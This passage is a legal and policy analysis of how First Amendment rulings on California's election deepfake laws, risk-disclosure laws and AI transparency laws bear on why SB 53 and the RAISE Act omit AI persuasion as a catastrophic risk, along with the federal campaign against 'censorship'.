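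A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it prohibits. Mendez found that nobody could reliably predict what would harm a candidate's "electoral prospects". He imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else. At the hearing, a year into the case, he had asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the most famous example, and the state's lawyer took no position. That was probably the most damaging moment for the state's defense.

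The order's reasoning applies more broadly than the order itself, which stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the Bee and Rickert but does not mention anyone else. Other judges may find Mendez's reasoning persuasive, but a trial judge's decision does not bind them.

### The appeal, Hawaii and Minnesota

California did not appeal the AB 2839 decision, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. It did appeal the AB 2655 judgment on September 19, 2025, and that case is before the Ninth Circuit as No. 25-6138. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents answered on March 11. In August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page on the case listed no argument or decision.

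Even if the state wins on Section 230, it could still lose AB 2655 on First Amendment grounds. If the Ninth Circuit vacates the judgment, California's promise not to enforce the law ends, and the First Amendment claims that Mendez set aside could proceed. Rumble and the Bee have asked the appeals court to rule on those claims now if it disagrees with Mendez. According to their brief, the state has conceded that AB 2655 is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. They also have support from beyond the political right, including the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which filed a brief on their side with the First Amendment Coalition.

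A federal judge also blocked Hawaii's similar law on January 30, 2026, in a case brought by the Babylon Bee. In Minnesota, Kohls and state representative Mary Franson sued on September 27, 2024, over a law against AI-made depictions of candidates. Kohls's lawyers' page lists no outcome for that suit, so the California and Hawaii results are not necessarily a complete record of how these laws do in court.

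### Whether the rulings shaped SB 53

The dates limit how much the deepfake cases can explain.

| Date | Election deepfake laws | Frontier AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | First version of AB 2655 | |
| June 2024 | | SB 1047 lists weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime |
| September 2024 | Newsom signs AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sues | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2, 2024 | Mendez blocks most of AB 2839 | |
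| March 2025 | | First text of New York's RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | | SB 53 lists four dangerous capabilities |
| August 5, 2025 | Mendez rules that Section 230 defeats AB 2655 | |
| August 29, 2025 | Mendez rules that AB 2839 violates the First Amendment | |
| September 5, 2025 | | Last major amendments to SB 53 |

Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, the source of most of SB 53's list, when Mendez issued his first ruling, so none of Mendez's decisions can explain why SB 1047 left persuasion out. Its drafters could still have been thinking of *Alvarez* or *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which were more than ten years old.

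The October 2024 injunction came early enough to affect SB 53. Wiener could have read it that winter and decided not to add a category that might provoke the same plaintiffs. Nothing in the record shows that he did, or that anyone had suggested such a category to him. The August 2025 rulings came after the July list, and the last of them came one week before the final amendments, so they could at most have discouraged a late addition.

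Legislators' handling of AB 2655 also counts against the idea that fear of litigation kept persuasion out. They passed the bill, and Newsom signed it, despite warnings from their own committees, which Alliance Defending Freedom's brief quotes. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that the bill restricted political speech and would probably face a Section 230 challenge. It said it was "safe to say" that opponents would sue and that the bill was arguably vulnerable. The Assembly's judiciary committee noted that the First Amendment protects even false speech, and relayed a concern from the ACLU and industry groups that platforms would block too much.

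These warnings also show that the legislature's staff write down free speech problems when they see them. That makes their silence about SB 53's reporting duties more significant, but not their silence about persuasion, because persuasion was never in the bill.

The free speech explanation remains plausible in part, because losing in court may have led the legislature to heed warnings in 2025 that it had ignored in 2024. Wiener, a senator, also wrote neither deepfake bill, since both began in the Assembly. But the rulings could only help explain why persuasion wasn't added later, because the list had already left it out for other reasons.

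The rulings were also a poor guide to what SB 53 could have included. AB 2839 punished speakers and AB 2655 made platforms take speech down, while SB 53 makes developers describe their own risk assessments. Section 230 probably would not have protected a developer from a duty to report on persuasion, because it covers information provided by someone else, and the developer would be writing the report itself. The alternatives Mendez recommended to California included committees on deceptive election content. Requiring developers to measure how well their models persuade would also be a way to gather information, though it would involve giving orders to private companies.

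Some of his objections would also have applied to SB 53 if it had listed a risk of "harming electoral prospects" or "undermining confidence in elections", wording that he found vague and biased toward one viewpoint. Drafters could have avoided both problems with a neutral measure, such as how far a model moves people's opinions in either direction.

Mendez's reasoning about the label would have been harder to avoid. When he rejected the comparison with campaign finance, he relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision under which even a pure transparency law must pass strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. SB 53 is a transparency law, so a challenge to a persuasion category would have depended heavily on whether a court regarded a developer's risk report as commercial speech.

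## Court rulings on laws that make companies report risks

If SB 53 had listed persuasion as a catastrophic risk, companies would have had to address it in their frameworks and transparency reports. The closest precedents are therefore rulings on other laws that require companies to report on risky products or harmful content. Since 2024, the Ninth Circuit has blocked reporting requirements in four California laws. It let one set of climate reports go ahead, and a trial judge has let California keep enforcing a law on AI training data.

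The outcomes of these cases depended mostly on whether the judges regarded the required report as commercial speech. The state has so far prevailed where they did and applied *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*, but it lost where they did not and applied strict scrutiny.

### From the lenient test to strict scrutiny

Until recently, courts usually applied *Zauderer* to laws that made businesses disclose facts, and most of those laws survived. Sokhansanj and Arnold begin their account of the change with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a Supreme Court case about crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, in part because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

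After *NIFLA*, companies could argue that even a true statement is too controversial for the lenient test. The decision also restated the presumption against compelled speech, which mattered more in the later California cases.

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a risk-reporting requirement in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a suit by a technology trade group. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online services to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment, a report on the risks their products posed to children and the steps they would take to reduce them. The judges decided that the reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. To do that, a company must decide which material is harmful, and much of what a website carries is lawful speech by other people. The judges concluded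 that the requirement "falls well short of satisfying strict First Amendment scrutiny," as quoted by the Reporters Committee, which had told the court that parts of the law would impair young people's access to news.

Of the laws in these cases, the Design Code is the most similar in structure to SB 53. Both make a company look for dangers in its own product, write them down and explain what it will do about them. SB 53 covers weapons, crimes and loss of control, while the dangers in the Design Code included exposure to speech. Adding persuasion to SB 53 would have made it more like the Design Code, which lost in court.

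*X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided the following month, concerned a law that required less. California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, covered social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. Twice a year, they had to tell the attorney general whether their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. They also had to report how many posts users or staff had flagged in each category, what the company did about them, and how many people had seen them. The law did not require companies to adopt definitions or remove posts. A company that omitted or misstated something material could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

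The trial judge, William Shubb, let the law stand in December 2023. He admitted that the reports did not easily fit the usual idea of commercial speech, since they were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them. But he applied *Zauderer*, as two appeals courts had done for disclosure laws in Texas and Florida. He reasoned that companies only had to identify their existing policies, and that a report could be uncontroversial even if its subject was controversial.

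The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Judge Milan Smith (2024) started from the usual definition of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The Ninth Circuit had extended that definition to contract negotiations and product warnings because they tell people the terms of a deal. The AB 587 reports went further because they revealed whether a company believed that certain kinds of speech should be defined and banned. In close cases, courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The reports failed at least two parts of this three-part test.

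Smith accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but thought its opinions about those policies were different in kind. To fill in the report, a company might have to reveal whether it regarded slogans from a campus protest as hate speech, or posts about election fraud as misinformation. In Smith's view, it made no difference that the company had already written those opinions into a policy, and customers' interest in them was not enough. If it were, Smith pointed out, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations.

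California argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" The state also emphasized that a company with no definition of hate speech could say so. Smith called this "immaterial or at least non-dispositive", because the report was still noncommercial speech. New York's courts have since treated a similar option as a reason to save the Hateful Conduct Law, so a law that requires companies to publish whatever policy they have may fare better in New York than in California.

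Smith's classification of the reports practically decided the case, because the state never argued that AB 587 could pass strict scrutiny. He suggested two milder laws. One would require a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories of content, without defining them. The other would require it to publish a sample of the posts it removed, without giving reasons. But in a footnote he declined to say whether either law would be constitutional. Eric Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objected that options that might also be unconstitutional are not really alternatives. That seems right, and it means that anyone who drafts a reporting law along these lines can't be sure the court would uphold it.

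Smith also left undecided whether California could require companies to describe how they enforce their rules in general, without naming categories such as misinformation. A law that required AI developers to describe how they look for serious risks, and let them choose which risks, would resemble that undecided part of AB 587, but SB 53 names the risks.

### The ruling on AI training data

California has had more success defending AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law.

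The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of Judge Bernal's order. Bernal reasoned that the training data summaries were commercial speech because they helped people compare AI models before choosing one. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. Some customers might look for political bias in the data, and Bernal thought they were entitled to do so.

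xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change what its models say by exposing what goes into them. It pointed to a passage in the legislative record about "implicit and explicit biases" in data. Bernal was unimpressed, because the passage came from a labor federation that supported the bill and nothing like it appeared in the law.

Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has made limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. The choice made California's victory less secure, because under *Central Hudson* xAI can still try to prove that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state demanded more than it needed. Bernal wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not the likelihood of success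 that an injunction requires.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state asked the judges to affirm, citing an important interest in transparency. On July 22, 2026, two groups of outsiders filed briefs on the state's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one of them, which asks for a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and lists the briefing as ongoing.

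The other brief, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. It relies heavily on Koh (2025), a Ninth Circuit opinion about an Oregon law on drug prices, in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*. Judge Lucy Koh reasoned that tests designed for advertising do not suit reports that the law requires companies to write. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith had treated the platforms' lack of an economic motive for their reports as a point against California. If the judges in the xAI case follow Koh's reasoning, more reports will count as commercial speech, very likely including some that SB 53 requires.

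A win for California would still be only limited help in defending a persuasion clause. Bernal emphasized that AB 2013 did nothing to steer what models say. A state would find it harder to argue the same for a persuasion clause, because the clause would be entirely about what models say and how it affects listeners.

### The climate ruling

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a case about two climate disclosure laws that Newsom signed in October 2023. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. SB 53 uses the same $500 million figure to define a large developer.

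According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 253. Business groups challenged SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024, arguing among other things that the laws compelled speech. One of Wiener's own reporting laws was therefore in court under the First Amendment when he was rewriting SB 53 in the summer of 2025. This makes it much more likely that he knew the compelled speech problem well, but it does not show that he connected it with persuasion.

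The California Chamber of Commerce was one of the plaintiffs, according to the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The Chamber was already making a free speech argument in court, so it is very unlikely to have left that argument out of its letters on SB 53 by mistake.

The trial judge, Otis Wright, refused to block either climate law on August 13, 2025, about three weeks before SB 53's last major amendments. He rejected the state's claim that the reports were like securities filings and so largely escaped the First Amendment. But he regarded them as commercial speech, which would have encouraged a legislator who wanted to make companies report risks.

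On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision. It distinguished three kinds of report.

The Ninth Circuit let reporting under California's SB 253 go ahead for companies' own emissions, including those from the electricity they buy. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated the figures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to investors. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. It credited studies that found mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

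The court held that reports on emissions by suppliers and customers depend too much on other people's conduct to count as commercial speech. The reporting requirement probably fails strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect the data from others or use estimates such as industry averages, and the judges thought neither was accurate enough to justify the requirement. The state could instead have produced its own estimates or encouraged voluntary reporting.

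**Climate-related financial risk.** All three judges agreed that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports that they objected to making companies share "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject. The law would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans. The court had already paused SB 261 in November 2025.

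The decision concerns preliminary injunctions, so the trial court has not yet ruled on the merits. Either side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Judge Mark Bennett, who also sat on the panel in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, would have blocked both laws entirely.

### What the climate ruling means for reports on AI risk

A state can fairly safely require a company to report measurements of its own activities, but a requirement to provide forecasts mixed with opinions about what matters is vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Risk reports usually contain both kinds of content. SB 261 relied on a standard template that covers how a company governs, assesses and manages climate risk and which metrics it uses. SB 53's frameworks are structured in much the same way.

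The ruling makes SB 53's existing duties look more vulnerable than they did in 2025. California would still have a good defense, because whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent is a technical question about the company's own product, which the company can answer without taking a position on any political dispute. The report is therefore more like a product warning than a climate forecast is, at least as long as the listed dangers stay outside party politics.

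Adding persuasion to these laws would weaken that answer. A developer would have to say which influence is improper, which is itself a political question. It would also have to trace harm through the customer who runs the model, the people who read its messages and what those people later decide to do. The judges thought a supplier's emissions were too remote from the reporting company, and a changed vote is at least as remote from the developer. A weapon that a customer builds with a model's help is also remote from the developer, though less so.

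California openly wanted companies to emit less, and the court accepted this as a substantial interest that the emissions reports served. But if a state presented studies showing that persuasion reports made chatbots less persuasive, it would be proving that the reports suppressed speech, and suppressing speech is a suspect goal under *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The state would do better to argue that the reports inform the public and leave out any effect on the models.

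A legally doubtful clause can also endanger the rest of a law. The Ninth Circuit sent SB 253 back to Wright to decide whether the duty to report suppliers' emissions is severable, meaning that the law can stand without it. If he rules that it is not, all of SB 253 could be struck down. Smith left the same question open for AB 587, but noted that California courts normally uphold the valid part of a law that has a severability clause. Even a small risk of losing the whole law would give a sponsor a reason to leave persuasion out of a bill that looked defensible without it.

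### Four versions of a persuasion clause

How serious these problems are depends on the clause's wording. The table lists four hypothetical additions to SB 53 and the test the Ninth Circuit would most likely apply to each.

| Version | Possible wording | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on release | A large developer may not release a model that can substantially change users' political opinions | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
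| Duty to assess | A framework must explain how the developer assesses and mitigates the risk of harmful persuasion | Strict scrutiny | Probably blocked |
| Duty to report tests | A transparency report must state whether the developer has tested how far the model changes people's opinions and, if so, how it did the test and what it found | *Central Hudson* | Uncertain, with a fair chance of survival |
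| Finding | Advanced AI may pose catastrophic risks, including large-scale manipulation | None, because it imposes no duty | Safe |

California would probably begin by defending the bar on release as product regulation. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which concerned Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, explains that the counselor who sued used only speech, so the justices treated the ban as a restriction on speech even though Colorado called it a rule about treatment. They required strict scrutiny because the ban also dictated which views she could express. A state therefore cannot count on avoiding the First Amendment by classifying conversation as a treatment or a product. A chatbot differs from the counselor, however, because it has no license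 to practice and, if Peter Salib is right, no speech rights.

If the First Amendment does apply, the word "political" makes the bar content-based. The Ninth Circuit reached that conclusion in October 2026 about SB 399, a California law that stopped employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. In *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Richard Tallman used strict scrutiny because the law applied only when employers discussed those subjects, and he rejected the state's argument that workers were a "captive audience". This weakens any argument that people who rely on a chatbot every day cannot escape its influence, because a worker whose job depends on attending a meeting is much more captive than someone using a chatbot.

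Drafters could delete "political" and ban any model above a certain level of persuasiveness. The ban would then depend on how persuasive the speech is, and under *Sorrell*, fear that speech will persuade people does not justify silencing it.

A duty to assess persuasion risks would be the most natural way to add a fourth item to SB 53's list, and it is nearly the same requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. A developer would have to give an opinion on which persuasion is harmful and then reduce that persuasion, or face a penalty for not following its own framework.

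A developer might try to comply by writing that it does not consider any persuasion by its models harmful. Smith's answer to California about AB 587 suggests that this would not save the clause. Google DeepMind's existing threshold for harmful manipulation would not help either, because a company can hold an opinion and still object when the state orders it to publish one.

Limiting "harmful persuasion" to fraud or impersonation would avoid most of the constitutional problem, but it would also exclude most of what worries people about persuasive AI.

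Under the clause requiring developers to report tests, a developer might report that its model moved the opinions of 2,000 adults by an average of nine points out of 100 compared with a control group. That is a measurement of the company's own product, like a figure for its own emissions. The clause also resembles the first of Smith's suggested alternatives, because it requires a company to say whether it does something but not to give its views on the subject.

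Sokhansanj and Arnold advise asking for facts rather than judgments, and this version does that better than the duty to assess. They also advise tying a disclosure to the product and to what its users need to know, and not making businesses adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. They suspect that judges already distinguish, without saying so, between disclosures that explain how a product works and disclosures that suggest it is harmful. A bare test result is the first kind, or close to it.

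California would then have to satisfy the *Central Hudson* test. It could argue that schools choosing an AI tutor and companies whose staff take advice from a chatbot have a practical reason to know how easily the model sways people. It would need evidence that customers use figures on this, since Bernal noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. The required disclosure would have to stay short. If the state also chose the test questions and made developers test their models on abortion or immigration, it would bring back the controversy the clause was meant to avoid.

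The best objection to this version is that the number could mislead. A developer could cite the weak everyday effect that Velez and colleagues found and argue that a laboratory score makes its product sound more powerful than it is. The state could answer much of this objection by letting the company describe its method and add any context it likes, which the clause already allows in part.

The clause also has a practical weakness, because a company that has tested nothing can comply by saying so. A company that expects an embarrassing result therefore has a reason not to test. California could inform the public better by requiring a test, but it would then have to specify what counts as one, and challengers could dispute each detail in court.

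Under *Meese v. Keene*, a legislative finding about manipulation that imposes no duties is very likely safe in itself. It would create legal risk only in a suit over the rest of the law, where a challenger could cite it as proof that California wanted to influence what models tell people. xAI failed to prove a hidden aim behind AB 2013 because the remark about biased data came from a supporter of the bill, whereas a finding would be in the law itself. The risk is still small because the Ninth Circuit does not strike down laws over a legislature's motives. For that reason, Judge Smith gave no weight in *X Corp. v. Bonta* to claims that officials had hoped to pressure platforms.

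A cautious lawyer in 2025 could have reached most of these conclusions, since *NIFLA*, *Sorrell*, *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta* had all been decided. The lawyer would have firmly warned Wiener against the ban and the duty to assess, been less certain about a duty to report tests, and had little reason to object to a legislative finding. Free speech law is therefore a good reason to leave persuasion off the operative list, but it hardly justifies leaving it out of the laws entirely.

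### The weapons item under the same tests

SB 53's item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also concerns what a model says. A chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent by producing text, just as it argues for a tax cut by producing text. A rule that depends on the subject of that text is content-based in both cases. If that alone decided whether a rule is constitutional, the weapons item would be as doubtful as a persuasion clause.

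American law treats instructions for crime differently from arguments for it. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* usually protects a speaker who says that people ought to rob banks. But someone who gives a robber the combination to the vault, knowing what it is for, is an accomplice, even if the help consisted only of words. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this distinction to a manual for hit men that a contract killer had followed in murdering three people. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals.

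The main reason for the difference is how the harm comes about. An argument for violence does nothing until it convinces someone, and other people can answer it before then. Its harm comes through the listener's own judgment, which the First Amendment is supposed to protect from government interference. Instructions give someone who is already convinced the ability to act, and criticism can't stop them from working. They also express no opinion on a public question, so a state that restricts them is less likely to be favoring one side of a debate.

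Instructions still have some free speech protection. A chemistry textbook is lawful even if a poisoner buys a copy. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it that way. An AI developer usually has neither that intent nor that knowledge, so a court might treat much of a model's technical help as protected speech and ask California to justify any restriction. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information would help the state do so, because it removes most of what a textbook contains.

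A bar on releasing a model that gives expert help with a pathogen would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, for three reasons that don't apply to a bar on persuasive models. Nobody disputes that preventing mass death is a compelling interest. Fact-checking or public education would not protect anyone from a released pathogen. The state could define the danger without mentioning anyone's beliefs.

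SB 53 contains no such bar, so the more immediate question is whether California can make companies report on weapons risks. Smith's objection to AB 587 has little force here, because a developer reveals no political opinion by treating help with nerve gas as dangerous. *NetChoice v. Bonta* is a closer comparison, since SB 53 also makes companies assess and mitigate the risk from certain content. But the Design Code, the law at issue in that case, made companies judge lawful material that children might see, while SB 53's weapons provision concerns help that a state may often punish.

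The climate ruling would help a challenger most. Part of the case against SB 261 was that it required predictions, and a report on whether a model might help someone kill 50 people is a prediction about strangers' future behavior. The judges also noted that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. A challenger could make the same argument about weapons, since the state could require safeguards instead of reports. This argument would work less well against a persuasion report, because regulating persuasion directly would raise a worse constitutional problem than the report does.

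California could probably best defend the weapons item by emphasizing the parts closest to measurement, such as the results of a company's tests for dangerous knowledge. The thresholds and predictions are harder to defend as facts, for both weapons and persuasion. But for weapons, the state can at least show that the judgments it asks for are not politically contested.

### Whether anyone has challenged SB 53

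Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss SB 53 and AB 2013 together in their June 2026 survey, but the only lawsuit they describe over an AI transparency law is xAI's suit against AB 2013. xAI appears to have prepared to comply with SB 53 at about the time it went to court over its training data. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that xAI published on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

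Commercial interest probably explains the lack of a lawsuit against SB 53 better than constitutional law does. xAI told Bernal that AB 2013 would force it to disclose trade secrets, while SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a kind of document that several of them were already publishing. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 is constitutional, though it suggests that developers did not think the law's existing list of risks was worth fighting. A duty to assess "harmful persuasion" would have given developers, and the business groups that sued over the climate laws, a much better case.

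## The federal campaign against "censorship" and state AI laws

Free speech objections can also influence legislators without a lawsuit. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration and its allies in Congress have treated much official action against "misinformation" as censorship, and have applied that view to AI. If the drafters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act expected federal officials to attack a persuasion category, they had a reason to leave it out even if they thought it would hold up in court.

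### The conservative objection

Conservatives argue that officials and companies call opinions "misinformation" because they dislike them, then use the label to justify suppressing lawful speech, often by conservatives. Some of the suppressed claims later turn out to be true, or at least reasonable. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that made this complaint official policy. The order, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025), accuses the Biden administration of suppressing speech by "exerting substantial coercive pressure on third parties, such as social media companies". It tells federal agencies to stop any such conduct and the attorney general to investigate federal conduct over the previous four years.

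AI safety rules could do the same thing less visibly. The author of a removed post can complain, but when a company trains a model to avoid an opinion, perhaps nobody notices. If a state told developers to reduce "manipulation of public opinion", the developers would have to decide which arguments were manipulative, and a company worried about fines might guess at the views of the state's officials, who in California and New York are mostly Democrats.

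SB 53's confidential risk summaries add to the worry. If they covered persuasion, state employees would have an opportunity to talk privately with AI companies about how models influence people, much as federal officials once discussed vaccine posts with Facebook. This is a serious objection to a persuasion category, even if everyone acts in good faith.

A state could address part of this concern by asking companies only for a neutral measurement, but an official could still call a company and ask what it planned to do about the result.

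### What *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

The best evidence for the conservative complaint comes from a lawsuit that Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users brought against dozens of federal officials in 2022. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes the correspondence they obtained. In 2021 White House staff repeatedly pushed Facebook to suppress posts that discouraged vaccination. One official complained about a post that was still up, writing that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another, unhappy with Facebook's answers, wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it." In public, White House spokespeople raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, both very important to the platforms.

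The other main example comes from the 2020 election. The FBI warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked material, and some then banned posts containing such material. A month before the vote, several platforms suppressed a news report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, because they believed it came from a Russian operation. The laptop was genuine, and federal prosecutors later used it as evidence against him. Facebook also demoted what it called conspiracy theories about the origin of the coronavirus, which intelligence agencies still disagree about.

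Defenders of the officials reply that the companies often acted on their own judgment, and the record partly supports them. Facebook had been demoting misleading claims about elections since 2016, and it expanded its rules on COVID-19 in early February 2021, before the White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also told officials several times that a post the officials had flagged broke no rule.

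Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, also said that many of the trial judge's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". For example, the judge had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests", but the document he cited was about a portal for reporting problems like an account that impersonated Biden's granddaughter.

The justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so they did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. None of the plaintiffs could show that a particular official was likely to make a particular platform restrict their speech in the near future. Most of the pressure had subsided by 2022. Barrett wrote that the Court expressed no view on the test the lower court had used to decide when the government is responsible for a private company's moderation. She also accepted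 that officials had "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' decisions. People are therefore wrong to cite *Murthy* as proof that there was no censorship or as permission for officials to pressure platforms.

Justice Samuel Alito (2024), dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have let at least one plaintiff's suit continue. Facebook was still restricting posts by Jill Hines, a health care activist, when she sued, and Alito argued that it did so partly because the White House had pushed it to change its policies. The National Constitution Center quotes him as saying that the White House's campaign had "all the hallmarks of coercion." Barrett agreed that Hines had the best case of the plaintiffs, but thought it too weak to support a prediction of future harm.

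In March 2026, after Trump returned to office, the Justice Department agreed to settle the case through a consent decree, which a judge can enforce. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a federal cybersecurity agency may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. They can still give companies information or tell them that a post is false. The decree also recognizes that labeling speech "misinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection. It covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, but no AI developer.

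*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) presented the settlement as a conclusion that the government had censored Americans. Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. In May the Justice Department settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, and one of its officials accused the previous administration of "blatant viewpoint discrimination" (Justice Department, 2026).

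These settlements are weak evidence because the administration already agreed with the other side's account of events. The Justice Department made a better argument when it cited the trial court's finding that officials had likely caused platforms to remove some of the plaintiffs.

### Civil libertarians outside the Republican Party

The states split by party in *Murthy*. New York's attorney general led a brief supporting the Biden administration, and California's joined it, while Montana's led one for the plaintiffs. Among civil liberties groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported the plaintiffs, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Knight First Amendment Institute and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press supported neither side, according to the list of briefs in the Supreme Court's opinion.

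These groups object to official pressure on speech whichever party applies it. FIRE's lawyers represented Eugene Volokh in his challenge to New York's Hateful Conduct Law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which conservatives often see as a liberal opponent, had warned that California's AB 2655 would make platforms block too much.

The ACLU also represented the National Rifle Association in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which the Supreme Court decided a month before *Murthy*. The NRA alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun-rights advocacy. The justices ruled unanimously that such coercion, if the NRA could prove it, would violate the First Amendment. New York later put the RAISE Act's new office in the same department. So a New York drafter could have worried about giving state officials a say over how AI models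 argue without being a conservative or fearing conservatives.

### How the objection reached AI

House Republicans extended their censorship inquiry to AI companies in March 2025. The House Judiciary Committee's list of correspondence shows that its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote on March 13 to companies including Adobe and Alphabet, asking about "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies". The letters concerned past pressure from federal officials, not state safety laws. But companies could infer from them that Congress might later read their conversations with regulators about what models should and shouldn't say.

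The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed technology companies in February 2025 about foreign censorship of American speech. Its *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) describes letters reminding ten technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to produce their communications with European officials. The European Union's code of practice for AI lists harmful manipulation as a risk, so a developer that discusses that risk with EU officials might have to disclose the discussion to the committee.

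On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. One section, on free speech, deals with a guide that companies use voluntarily to find and manage dangers in their AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the White House tells it to take out any mention of misinformation, climate change or diversity programs. This instruction is the clearest case of the federal government removing a subject close to persuasion from a list of AI risks because of a concern about speech.

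Persuasion is a different risk from misinformation, though, because true claims can also change people's minds, and much of AI's persuasive power comes from accurate claims. NIST could delete every reference to misinformation and still measure how much AI changes people's minds. But a state drafter reading the plan would probably not have relied on that distinction, since an opponent could easily ignore it.

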